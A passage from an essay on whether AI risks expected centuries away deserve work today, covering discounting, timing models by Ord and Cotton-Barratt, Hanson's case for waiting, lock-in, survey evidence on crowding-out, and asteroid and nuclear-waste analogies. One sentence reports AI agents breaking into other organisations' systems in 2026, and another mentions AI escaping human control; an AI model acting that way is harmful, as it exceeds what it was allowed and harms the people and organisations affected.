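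In 1928 Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit later compared it to caring less about a harm for every mile between us and the victim. Parfit accepted that later effects are often less certain and that later people may be richer. But he thought we should weigh those reasons directly, because they don't grow at a fixed yearly rate and sometimes don't apply at all.

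Other economists, most famously William Nordhaus, infer the rate from behaviour. People want to be paid for waiting, and interest rates show roughly how much. On this view, a government that uses a rate near zero replaces the public's preferences with a philosopher's and will fund projects that return less than ordinary investments. In the dispute over climate change, Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set pure time preference at 0.1 per cent a year, while Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent.

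People's behaviour is good evidence of how they trade their own spending this year against their own spending in ten years. It is much weaker evidence of how to weigh harm to people who won't be born for another century and can't take part in any market. The argument from investment returns is stronger, though it doesn't show that later deaths matter less. At 3 per cent a year, £1 invested today becomes about £370 in 200 years, which might buy far more protection than £1 buys now. That is a reason to save for the problem instead of working on it now, but only if somebody sets the money aside.

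The allowance for growth also suits some harms better than others. If growth accounts for 2 points of a 3 per cent discount rate, it makes sense to apply those points to a lost pound. They are much less suitable for discounting people's loss of control over the institutions they live under, which may be just as bad for the rich. Without those 2 points, the rate is 1 per cent, and the harm 200 years away keeps 14 per cent of its weight instead of 0.3 per cent.

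People who reject pure time preference still have one reason to discount everything, because humanity may not be around to suffer the harm. Stern based his 0.1 per cent on this risk. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, calls this risk the catastrophe rate. If some other disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, civilisation has an 82 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, but only a 13 per cent chance if the yearly risk is one in 100.

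Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations of the value of preventing human extinction often leave out this background risk. He finds that correcting this and two other mistakes puts the value substantially below the leading estimates. This is a good objection to treating distant risks as overwhelmingly important. But the irrelevance premise requires the much stronger claim that reducing those risks is worth practically nothing.

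### Discounting a date nobody knows

So far this section has assumed that the date of the harm is known. The forecaster in the breakthrough model was unsure of it, and gave an 80 per cent chance that ten breakthroughs were still needed, one after another, a 10 per cent chance that three were, and a 10 per cent chance that only one was. The average wait was 168 years. At a continuous discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a harm exactly 168 years away has a weight of e^(−0.03 × 168), or about 0.006.

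That calculation is wrong for this forecaster, because they don't know that strong AI will arrive on the average date. They should discount each possible date and then take the average. Each breakthrough has a 5 per cent yearly rate of arrival, so waiting for it multiplies the weight by 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.03) = 0.625 on average. Ten breakthroughs give 0.625^10, or about 0.009. Three give 0.244 and one gives 0.625. The overall weight is therefore

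0.8 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.244 + 0.1 × 0.625 ≈ 0.094.

This is nearly fifteen times the weight at the average date, and the same as the weight of a harm certain to come in 79 years. The two short chains have only 20 per cent of the probability but account for about 92 per cent of the weight.

| Discount rate | Weight of a harm in exactly 200 years | Weight under the forecaster's mixture | Share of that weight from the short chains |
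|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | 9.4% | 92% |
| 1% | 14% | 27% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 85% | 23% |

A forecaster who uses a high discount rate therefore still has reason to consider strong AI, but should concentrate on the chance that it comes early, because the high rate shrinks the weight of any later harm. With a low rate, the distant harm matters in its own right.

A sceptic can reduce the weight given to a distant risk more by persuading the forecaster that many breakthroughs are still missing than by raising the discount rate. Suppose the forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance, instead of 10, to three breakthroughs being missing, and does the same for one. The weight at a 3 per cent discount rate then falls from 0.094 to about 0.018, and those two cases still supply about half of it. If the forecaster is certain that ten are missing, the weight falls to 0.009. Discounting can therefore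 make a distant danger negligible only if the forecaster has already ruled out an early one.

Even at a weight of 0.094, a distant risk would deserve only about a tenth as much effort as a danger that was equally grave, equally easy to reduce and certain to strike today.

### Small chances

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 per cent said it would take more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that these researchers didn't see superintelligence as a threat. Russell, who had himself answered "more than 25 years", objected with Allan Dafoe in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by this logic we should also ignore climate change.

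Expecting a danger late is different from expecting no danger. But climate change is an imperfect comparison for strong AI, because today's emissions cause part of the later damage. It isn't obvious that anything people do today will cause harm from strong AI in 2300. The comparison works better for dependence on machines, since skills that people stop teaching now will be missing later.

A sceptic may also say that there are too many improbable dangers to plan for all of them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson's answer is to spread effort over future scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with something extra for extreme consequences. He gave this as a reason for futurists to spend less time on AI. But the same rule justifies a fair amount of work for a forecaster who gives strong AI a 14 per cent chance within 50 years, and very little for one who is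 certain of the ten-breakthrough chain and puts the chance at one in 3,600.

Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that planners are likely to neglect early arrival for a worse reason, which is that preparing for it will probably look foolish afterwards. Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of coming soon. In most of the other 99 per cent of cases, people will look back and feel that the chance was really zero. It is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on such work, even if it is a good bet.

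In his paper, he asks how to divide safety work between preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years and preparing for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher-year adds about a hundred times as much to the chance of success in the smaller effort.

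Only people alive now can prepare for early arrival, while the later problem will receive many more years of effort, from a richer world. This favours working on early arrival now. Cotton-Barratt's simpler model estimates the value of work on the early problem relative to the later one by multiplying three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with later arrival, how well aimed today's work is at the early problem compared with the later one, and how much more work the later problem will receive in total. The median estimates from colleagues he asked were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made extra work on the early problem about 3.3 times as valuable, even though they thought early arrival much less likely.

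His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1 per cent bigger today stays 1 per cent bigger. This removes much of the advantage of working on early arrival, because extra effort on the later problem has decades to attract more. With the median estimates, work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models, and takes the results as weak support for doing more about early arrival.

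"Weak" is accurate, because only five people answered most of the questions and they disagreed widely. In the simpler model, everyone's lowest answers make work on the early problem worth about an eighth as much as work on the later one, and everyone's highest answers make it worth about 150 times as much.

Cotton-Barratt also leaves out any arrival more than 70 years away, because he thinks current work probably matters less in that case. For the forecaster with the mixed view, that omits about 83 per cent of the probability. So he concedes much of what the sceptic says about the distant cases, but argues for starting early because the near ones deserve the effort.

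### Which work to do first

Some kinds of work keep their value better than others, so the choice is not simply between starting now and waiting. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* begins with the main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The closer a danger is, the better people can see what would reduce it. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the danger lay in another part of AI, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more.

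Ord then gives four reasons to start some things early:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it loses less by turning sooner.
- **Self-improvement.** People who get an education or build an effective organisation at the start can use it for the whole of the remaining time.
- **Growth.** Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much work after two or three decades. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast can also dilute a movement or break it apart.
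- **Serial depth.** Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research also has to happen in order, however many people are available.

He concludes that people should start with work that sets direction or builds general resources, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. His estimates, which he makes clear are guesses, are that nearsightedness could easily make specific research less than a tenth as valuable now as later, while work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable now as later. He also supports some early technical research, mainly because it shows whether a danger is real and gives the subject academic standing.

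Ord was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years, the period that surveys suggested at the time. His reasons for starting early are weaker over 200 years. A movement soon recruits the people who are easiest to interest and then stops growing, an education lasts one career, and an organisation founded today would have to keep its purpose through about seven generations. Serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, also matters less. Ord was least sure of this factor because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. But nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful, gets worse with every added decade.

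So Ord's essay doesn't refute the irrelevance premise for a danger that is certainly centuries off. It is more useful to someone who doesn't know the date. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people plan their work as a group. Although each person has to choose a project, a field can have some people preparing for 2035, others for 2080 and a few thinking about 2200.

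A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *timing of existential risk mitigation*, adds that the same risk can need different work at different times. If climate change has very large impacts in the next decade, the cause will probably be some unforeseen feedback rather than the slow build-up of warming. Likewise, the work on machine dependence in the next decade would be to keep doctors and programmers in practice, while preventing a whole society from losing control to strong AI might require something else.

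### The case for waiting

Hanson made the fullest case against early work in a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He thought AI would be an enormous part of the world when it arrived and would deserve plenty of attention then. But he argued that people will know more about it later and have more resources to spend on it, so anyone who wants to spend resources on it now has to show why this problem is an exception.

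He asks us to imagine making people in the year 1000 deal with today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could have founded a field to study nuclear war, but it would have achieved nothing. He says that a field is worth building only shortly before people need it, and that being too early by a factor of ten is "crazy".

He also points to how engineers prevent accidents that have never happened. The designers of a nuclear plant consider every possible failure, and every pair of failures, and change the design to deal with the worst combinations. They can do this because they already have a design. According to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a safety researcher who used to work alongside such engineers, their method depends on understanding exactly what the system should do in every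 situation. Nobody can specify that for a machine that depends on ten ideas nobody has discovered.

Most technologies also give warnings. Cars crash often, but each crash is small, so people could wait for real crashes and learn from them. Hanson expects AI to give similar warnings, since innovation usually consists of many small improvements. He cites the history of locomotives, whose performance rose fairly smoothly, and data on academic papers, where the few most-cited papers account for a small fraction of all citations.

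His remarks about small steps also apply to the early dates. He accepts that if AI could appear in one leap, with the same chance every year and an average wait of 200 years, there would be a half per cent chance of it appearing next year, and people should do something about it. If it instead takes many small steps, he argues, the wait might be 10 per cent shorter or longer than expected, but not much more than that.

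The breakthrough model partly supports him. With ten equal steps averaging 20 years each, the standard deviation of the total wait is 63 years, about a third of the average. With a hundred steps averaging two years each, the standard deviation falls to 20 years, a tenth of the average, and there is practically no chance of finishing within 50 years.

Early alarm could also do harm. Hanson says enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for 50 years, so few people will believe them when it comes. He fears the same will happen with warnings about AI risk. He also complains that AI risk takes up far too much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future, although whether one concern crowds out others is a factual question.

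Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, reaches a similar conclusion from the state of the science. In a 2015 interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), he compared early safety proposals to trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars", though he had no objection to raising awareness or exploring possibilities. In Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he says that strong AI is still many breakthroughs away, so nobody can work productively on its dangers. He worries that safety researchers' deductions fit together but can't be tested against the world, and he thinks that if we can't tell whether something is progress, it probably isn't.

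This argument is much better than the Mars remark. It explains why effort can fail even when the danger is real, and it doesn't depend on giving less weight to future people.

### What waiting requires

Hanson's case for waiting allows for some early work. He says the right number of people thinking about the problem is never zero, because somebody has to ask whether it is time to start. A dozen might be enough, or up to a hundred if the work also advances other subjects. He also suggests a system for tracking progress, so that people would know when to begin. He therefore rejects the strictest form of the premise, that a danger centuries away should not affect what anyone does now.

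Littman's comparison also fits some safety work much better than other work. Nobody could have designed an airbag without knowing how fast a car would travel or where the driver would sit. But people could have learned earlier how much force a human body can survive, and that would have been useful whatever vehicle came next. Similarly, research on how people come to over-trust machines doesn't depend on the way strong AI will work.

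Nuclear power is a more direct comparison. Enrico Fermi's team designed control rods before the first reactor ran, so engineers can sometimes make a technology safer before it exists. But the team had a specific reactor in mind and understood the reaction they wanted to control, so their work is closer to Hanson's view than to the idea of working from an abstract description.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to Littman that safety researchers have published a great deal without having a superintelligent AI to study. But Littman doubted whether such work was progress, and the amount published can't settle that. Their stronger reply is that AI is already in use, so researchers can study and improve its safety as it develops. Littman himself told Kaufman that getting better at specifying what we want from machines was a great research problem and useful today, though he didn't expect it to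 help with strong AI.

Hanson agrees about present systems, and told AI Impacts that it was a fine time to deal with concrete, current problems such as hackers and faked videos. The loss of skills to machines is now such a problem. A hospital can see which program its doctors use, test how well they work without it, and change their training. The case for waiting is no reason to delay this, because Hanson and Littman are arguing about dangers from machines nobody has built, while much of machine dependence comes from machines people already have.

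### Lead time

Waiting to work on machines that don't yet exist succeeds only if people get enough warning. Russell's central reply to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* is that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. He says that if astronomers found in 2019 that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. People would start at once because they couldn't say in advance how long the work would take.

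Russell also thinks Mars is the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggests we are more like people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat there.

Russell's general rule is right, but the asteroid example makes the case for haste look stronger than it is. The asteroid's date, size and path are known, so engineers would have something definite to work on. It is also only 50 years away. If it were due in 2319, people would surely track it and do some research, but they might sensibly leave the spacecraft to engineers with two more centuries of technology. Russell acknowledged in Scientific American that there are probably decades in which to plan for superintelligent machines. He was arguing against dismissing the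 problem, and didn't try to show that a wait of centuries would make no difference.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, goes further and says that safety may take even longer to develop than strong AI, so having a lot of time is no reason to relax. That is possible, but he gives no estimate of how long safety would take, and without one the same argument would justify starting work now on any danger, however distant.

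Whether to start now depends on the lead time, meaning the time that protective work needs however much anyone spends on it. Suppose it is 30 years. For the forecaster with the mixed view, starting today still leaves about a 10 per cent chance that strong AI arrives before the work is ready, and waiting 20 years to start raises that to about 14 per cent. A sceptic may reasonably think that 20 years of extra knowledge is worth the additional four percentage points of risk. If that knowledge cut the work from 30 years to ten, waiting would add no risk, because the work would be ready at the same time.

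Hanson's tracking system could do better than a fixed delay, because people would start work when they saw warning signs. Its value depends on how early they see them. The work takes 30 years. If people start when five breakthroughs are still missing, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that all five arrive before the work is done. With three missing, the chance is 19 per cent, and with one missing, it is 78 per cent. The system therefore works very well if people can tell that strong AI is five breakthroughs away, but badly if they notice only when one remains.

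The history of AI forecasting gives little reason to expect that experts can tell when strong AI is close. Hanson proposed asking people with long and broad experience of AI, and said in 2019 that he would be very surprised if any of them thought the field was almost there. By 2026 many researchers expected strong AI within a few years, but a fair number disagreed, which limits how useful expert opinion can be as a warning.

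The narrow range of dates Hanson expects also depends on a steady pace of research. If AI sped up research, it would shorten every remaining step at once, and even a large number of steps would not keep the forecast accurate. Hanson acknowledges that if the regime changes, "then past experience is not relevant".

His expectation about warnings has held up better. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 caused small-scale harm, people noticed, and the companies paused some of their work, which is roughly how he thought problems would emerge.

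Dependence gives poorer warnings, however. A car crash is obvious to everyone present, but a doctor who gradually gets worse at examining patients without AI may notice nothing as long as the AI is on. Researchers could spot the fall in detection in Poland only because they had results from before the AI arrived. So even on Hanson's terms there is work to do now, because someone has to measure people's skills before they decline, and nobody can take that measurement afterward.

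### Choices that are hard to undo

Waiting for more information is usually wise if every option stays open, but less so if some close in the meantime. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. People who plan for AI use the term lock-in for when an early decision shapes later events so thoroughly that later people can't practically reverse it. Dafoe and Russell attribute the danger of superintelligent AI partly to the "potential irreversibility" of deploying it.

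In the imaginary hospital, keeping the radiologists in practice costs little in the first years. After 30 years, everyone who learned the job without the program has retired, and the training course has closed. The hospital could still go back to working without the program, but it would have to find teachers, train a new generation and turn patients away in the meantime. More money would help with some of this, but the hospital couldn't hire anyone with 20 years' experience of reading scans unaided. Restoring a skill therefore takes much longer once nobody has it than while some people still do.

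With dependence on machines, delay itself can make the problem bigger. A society might find strong AI much harder to control in 2226 if its people had spent two centuries losing the habit of checking what machines decide. The asteroid argument doesn't account for this, because ignoring an asteroid makes it harder to deflect only by leaving less time.

That last step is speculative. A lost skill would have to stay lost for two centuries to matter in this way, and people have often revived crafts and rebuilt institutions in far less time. Each generation would also have its own reasons to fix the problem, since bad scans harm patients in 2060 as well as in 2226. Early protection can also cause lock-in. A rule that makes doctors read every tenth scan by hand might survive for decades after it has stopped helping anyone, and privacy rules written in the year 1000 would probably have been worse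 than having no rules.

Lock-in is therefore a good reason to protect things that are easy to keep and hard to recover, such as skills, records of how people did a job before machines did it, and the legal right to switch a system off. It is a poor reason to decide in detail now how people should govern strong AI. Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025) quotes Littman as saying that "we're in charge here" and that programs are not. That is true at present, and such protection is largely meant to keep it true.

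### When the premise holds

People today can safely leave a danger that is centuries away to later generations if early arrival is practically impossible, if a clear warning will come while there is still enough time to prepare, and if nothing that happens in the meantime will make the danger harder to deal with. Anyone who is sure of all three can ignore the danger whatever discount rate they use. Someone with a high rate of pure time preference doesn't need the last two, because a distant harm counts for almost nothing to them, but they still need early arrival to be practically impossible.

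The premise could also hold for a more pessimistic reason. If Littman is right that nothing people do now will help with strong AI, then working on it now is a waste, however soon it comes and even if the chance of disaster is 14 per cent. That would justify not working on specific technical designs, but it wouldn't justify neglecting to watch for signs of progress, which is useful because nobody knows when the designs will be needed.

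Some dangers, such as overpopulation on Mars, do meet the conditions. Billions of people would take a long time to arrive there, and nobody could miss it happening. Ng's example is a good one, but applying it to strong AI is a problem because the early arrival of strong AI is much harder to rule out.

Machine dependence does not meet the last condition, even if strong AI meets the other two, because people can lose skills before strong AI arrives, whether that takes 30 years or 300.

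## Studies of public attention and of planning for distant risks

Even worthwhile work can do harm if it takes people and money away from something more urgent. Ng made this complaint about fear of killer AI. Researchers can test his claim without knowing when strong AI will arrive, because it concerns what people pay attention to now.

### The crowding-out charge

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made an early version of this charge when she called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum 2016). The charge became much more common in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday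 when AI poses risks today. An essay in Scientific American complained that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" while the companies made only toothless promises to the White House.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the academic form of the argument, which is that a focus on existential risk takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that already fall mainly on marginalised communities. On this view, those communities have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes a milder argument in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It accepts that long-term risks are serious, but objects that AGI and superintelligence get outsized attention while existing models urgently need governing.

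The charge that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms assumes that attention and money for AI's dangers are more or less fixed, so that more for one means less for another. But people alarmed by one danger from AI may become more interested in the others. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, go through the charge premise by premise. Some critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and that the investment then caused the alarm. They accept that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves can distract from present harms, but they question whether those executives owe their prominence to talk of extinction.

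### Three survey experiments

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

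Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the average change in rating from reading the existential headlines.

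| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the eight figures remained statistically significant, all of them increases: the two in the first row and the +0.18 for immediate harm. In February, people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about present harms as well.

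Only the fall of 0.42 fits the crowding-out charge. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment didn't replicate it. The published June figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is possible. Participants in June also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

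This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But the participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. Rating scales also let people rate every problem as more serious, whereas a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject.

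*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. Most of the critics' complaints are about those open questions. Voters' worries do influence politicians, but the Scientific American essay was about what companies tell regulators, and the experiments didn't test regulators.

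### Papers and money

Concern about distant dangers has evidently not eliminated research on present harms. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified work on robustness, control and existential risk as safety, and work on fairness, accountability and social harm as ethics. They counted 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. But nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if no one had worried about extinction.

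Papers on AI "safety" also often address present problems rather than distant dangers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted 3,550 papers by the risks they address. The safety papers most often dealt with badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices, overfitting and faulty benchmarks, which are all faults in machines people already have. They classified people's tendency to trust AI too much, which is central to machine dependence, under AI ethics.

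The two fields are also fairly separate. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same type. This suggests that safety research has grown mainly by attracting its own people rather than taking them from ethics, though we can't tell from co-authorship records what anyone would have worked on otherwise. The separation is also less complete than that figure suggests, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had written on both subjects or used the vocabulary of both.

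The evidence on funding is patchier, but funders worried about extreme risks do favour AI. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophes, gave about 86 per cent of its grants that year to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

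But funding for work on present harms has grown too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* describes an earlier MIT and Harvard programme on the ethics and governance of AI that received $26 million between 2017 and 2022. In October 2025, ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur launched Humanity AI, which Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants* reports will spend $500 million over five years, roughly twenty times as much per year. Two programmes are too few to establish a trend, and the foundations might have given even more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Still, the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about distant dangers was taking money from a fixed total.

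Researchers also cannot use attention as a stand-in for money. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that the two are "systematically out of sync" even within AI safety. Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants would predict.

A better test would count the hours legislators spent on privacy or discrimination by AI before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. The results would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had come out six months earlier and was already changing what legislators talked about. Until someone does a study like this, the charge against institutions remains plausible but unproven.

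### Near-term and long-term

The charge also holds only if work can be sorted into present and distant. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that the division into two camps is a mistake. In their view, people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could shape what comes later. They add that people worried about today's harms could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

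In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) go further and break the distinction into four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. People who say "long-term" often mean very advanced AI with distant, speculative and enormous effects, but an issue can have some of these features without the others. For example, a present-day algorithm could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected cases like this because they fit neither camp. Dependence on machines is another such case, because today's programs could leave hospitals short of skilled doctors decades from now.

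The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead because of the Collingridge dilemma: people can't predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time the effects are obvious it is often too late to change them. Effects 5 to 15 years away may be close enough to foresee and still open to change. That range seems sensible for a hospital deciding how to train its doctors, although nobody has shown that forecasts that far ahead are accurate enough.

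Some work serves both camps. An article in TIME points out that outside audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems that escape human control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list seven problems that both fields study, including unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. A better method for explaining a model's answers would help both a patient who wants to challenge a diagnosis and an engineer who suspects that a model's outputs are deceptive.

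But the fields overlap only partly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also find subjects that are studied almost exclusively in one field, such as algorithmic management of workers in ethics and self-improving agents in safety. Calling the distinction confused won't help a funder who has one grant left and must still choose between those subjects.

### Asteroids

The search for dangerous asteroids is an example of planning for distant risks outside AI. In 1998 the US Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are big enough to cause damage worldwide. Astronomers met that target by about 2011. In 2005 Congress set a harder one, 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020, but only about 40 per cent had been found by then. In 2022 NASA committed about $1.2 billion to a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most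 of the rest.

NASA has also tested a defence. On 26 September 2022 it crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one and threatened nobody. The mission cost roughly $325 million. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA would have counted as a success. Debris flying off the surface made the push about 3.6 times as large as the spacecraft's impact alone would have. Although the physics was well understood, nobody could confidently predict the size of this effect beforehand, so engineers needed to practise on a real asteroid.

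Some of this work concerns dangers more than a century away. Astronomers estimate, partly from two years of tracking a spacecraft close to the asteroid Bennu, that it has about a one in 2,700 chance of hitting the Earth on 24 September 2182. People are measuring Bennu's path now and leaving the engineering, such as building a rocket to deflect it, for later. This is close to what Hanson recommends for AI.

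Asteroid forecasts also improve quickly as evidence comes in. In February 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent, and within days more observations reduced it to almost nothing. Forecasts of strong AI have not converged like this in sixty years. An asteroid also follows the same path whatever people say about it, while companies building AI respond to rules, rivals and forecasts.

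### Nuclear waste

Nuclear waste requires much longer plans. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about three-quarters of it remains after 10,000 years. The US Environmental Protection Agency first set a 10,000-year safety standard for a planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 2004 a federal court rejected that limit because the National Academy of Sciences had found that the highest doses might come much later. The agency's 2008 standard covers a million years. At almost any positive discount rate, harm that far off would count for almost nothing, so regulators cap the dose a person may receive in any year.

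The plan is to bury the waste deep in stable rock, behind several barriers that need no maintenance. In Finland, the company Posiva has dug tunnels more than 400 metres down at Olkiluoto, where it intends to seal spent fuel in copper canisters packed in clay. Nobody can test a canister for 10,000 years, but geologists can study how radioactive material moved through rock at natural sites. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium deposits sustained nuclear reactions about two billion years ago, and most of the plutonium stayed close to where it formed.

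The politics of nuclear waste have been harder to plan for than the geology. In 1982 Congress told the US government to start taking spent fuel from power companies by 1998. The government spent around $15 billion on Yucca Mountain, then abandoned it amid opposition from Nevada, and the country still has no permanent site for that fuel. Finland faced the same physics and started at about the same time, but it has got much further. Its government decided in 1983 to choose a site by 2000 and start disposal in 2020. It chose the site on time, and Posiva began a trial run without radioactive fuel in 2024.

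Even a good design can fail early through carelessness. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which takes waste from the US weapons programme, opened in 1999 under a standard that requires it to contain the waste for 10,000 years. In 2014 a drum burst there because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. The plant stopped taking waste for about three years.

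Nuclear waste planning most resembles AI where it depends on what people do. In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that there was no scientific way to estimate how likely future people were to drill into a repository by accident. It recommended assuming that someone does drill through and assessing how well the repository would hold up.

A hospital could likewise test how its doctors cope without the scan-reading program, even if it can't estimate the odds of a failure.

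In other ways both cases are much easier than strong AI. The asteroids and the waste already exist, and engineers can weigh them, model them and say roughly what would go wrong. Nobody can do that for strong AI, so neither case shows that people could design controls for strong AI now. Dependence on present AI falls in between, because researchers can study it but can't predict skill loss as reliably as radioactive decay.

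### Planning backwards from a remote society

In *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (2024), Shanshan Han, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, looks for guidance in a much less certain future. She imagines a society that has solved its energy problem, perhaps through nuclear fusion, and revised its theories of relativity and quantum mechanics. People carry chips in their bodies, and one vast network, which she calls the Internet of Everything, connects people, intelligent robots and objects. She describes six stages that lead to this society from today's models, which need large amounts of data, and says that reaching it may take more than several decades.

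From this she derives five tasks for AI safety in the 2020s:

- widening "AI safety" into "AI quality assurance", which also covers how well a system serves its users
- bringing in psychologists, historians, artists and others to help align AI with human values
- detecting and correcting hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up
- adapting AI to different users, such as children and adults
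- studying long, changing interactions between people and AI instead of single questions and answers

Nearly all the tasks on the list would still make sense without the vision. None of the five uses the new energy source or the revised physics. A chatbot should speak differently to a child, for example, even if fusion power never arrives. Han's own reasons for bringing in other disciplines are that current models understand ethics and culture poorly and that people already use them in finance, healthcare and education.

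The last task is based most on the vision, because Han explicitly infers it from the robots' complicated dealings with people. But she also cites two current papers with similar ideas, and people already hold long conversations with chatbots. The change of name to quality assurance also fits the future she imagines, in which people judge robots largely by how well they serve. The new name may even be a bad idea today, if it leads companies to treat a dangerous failure as another product defect.

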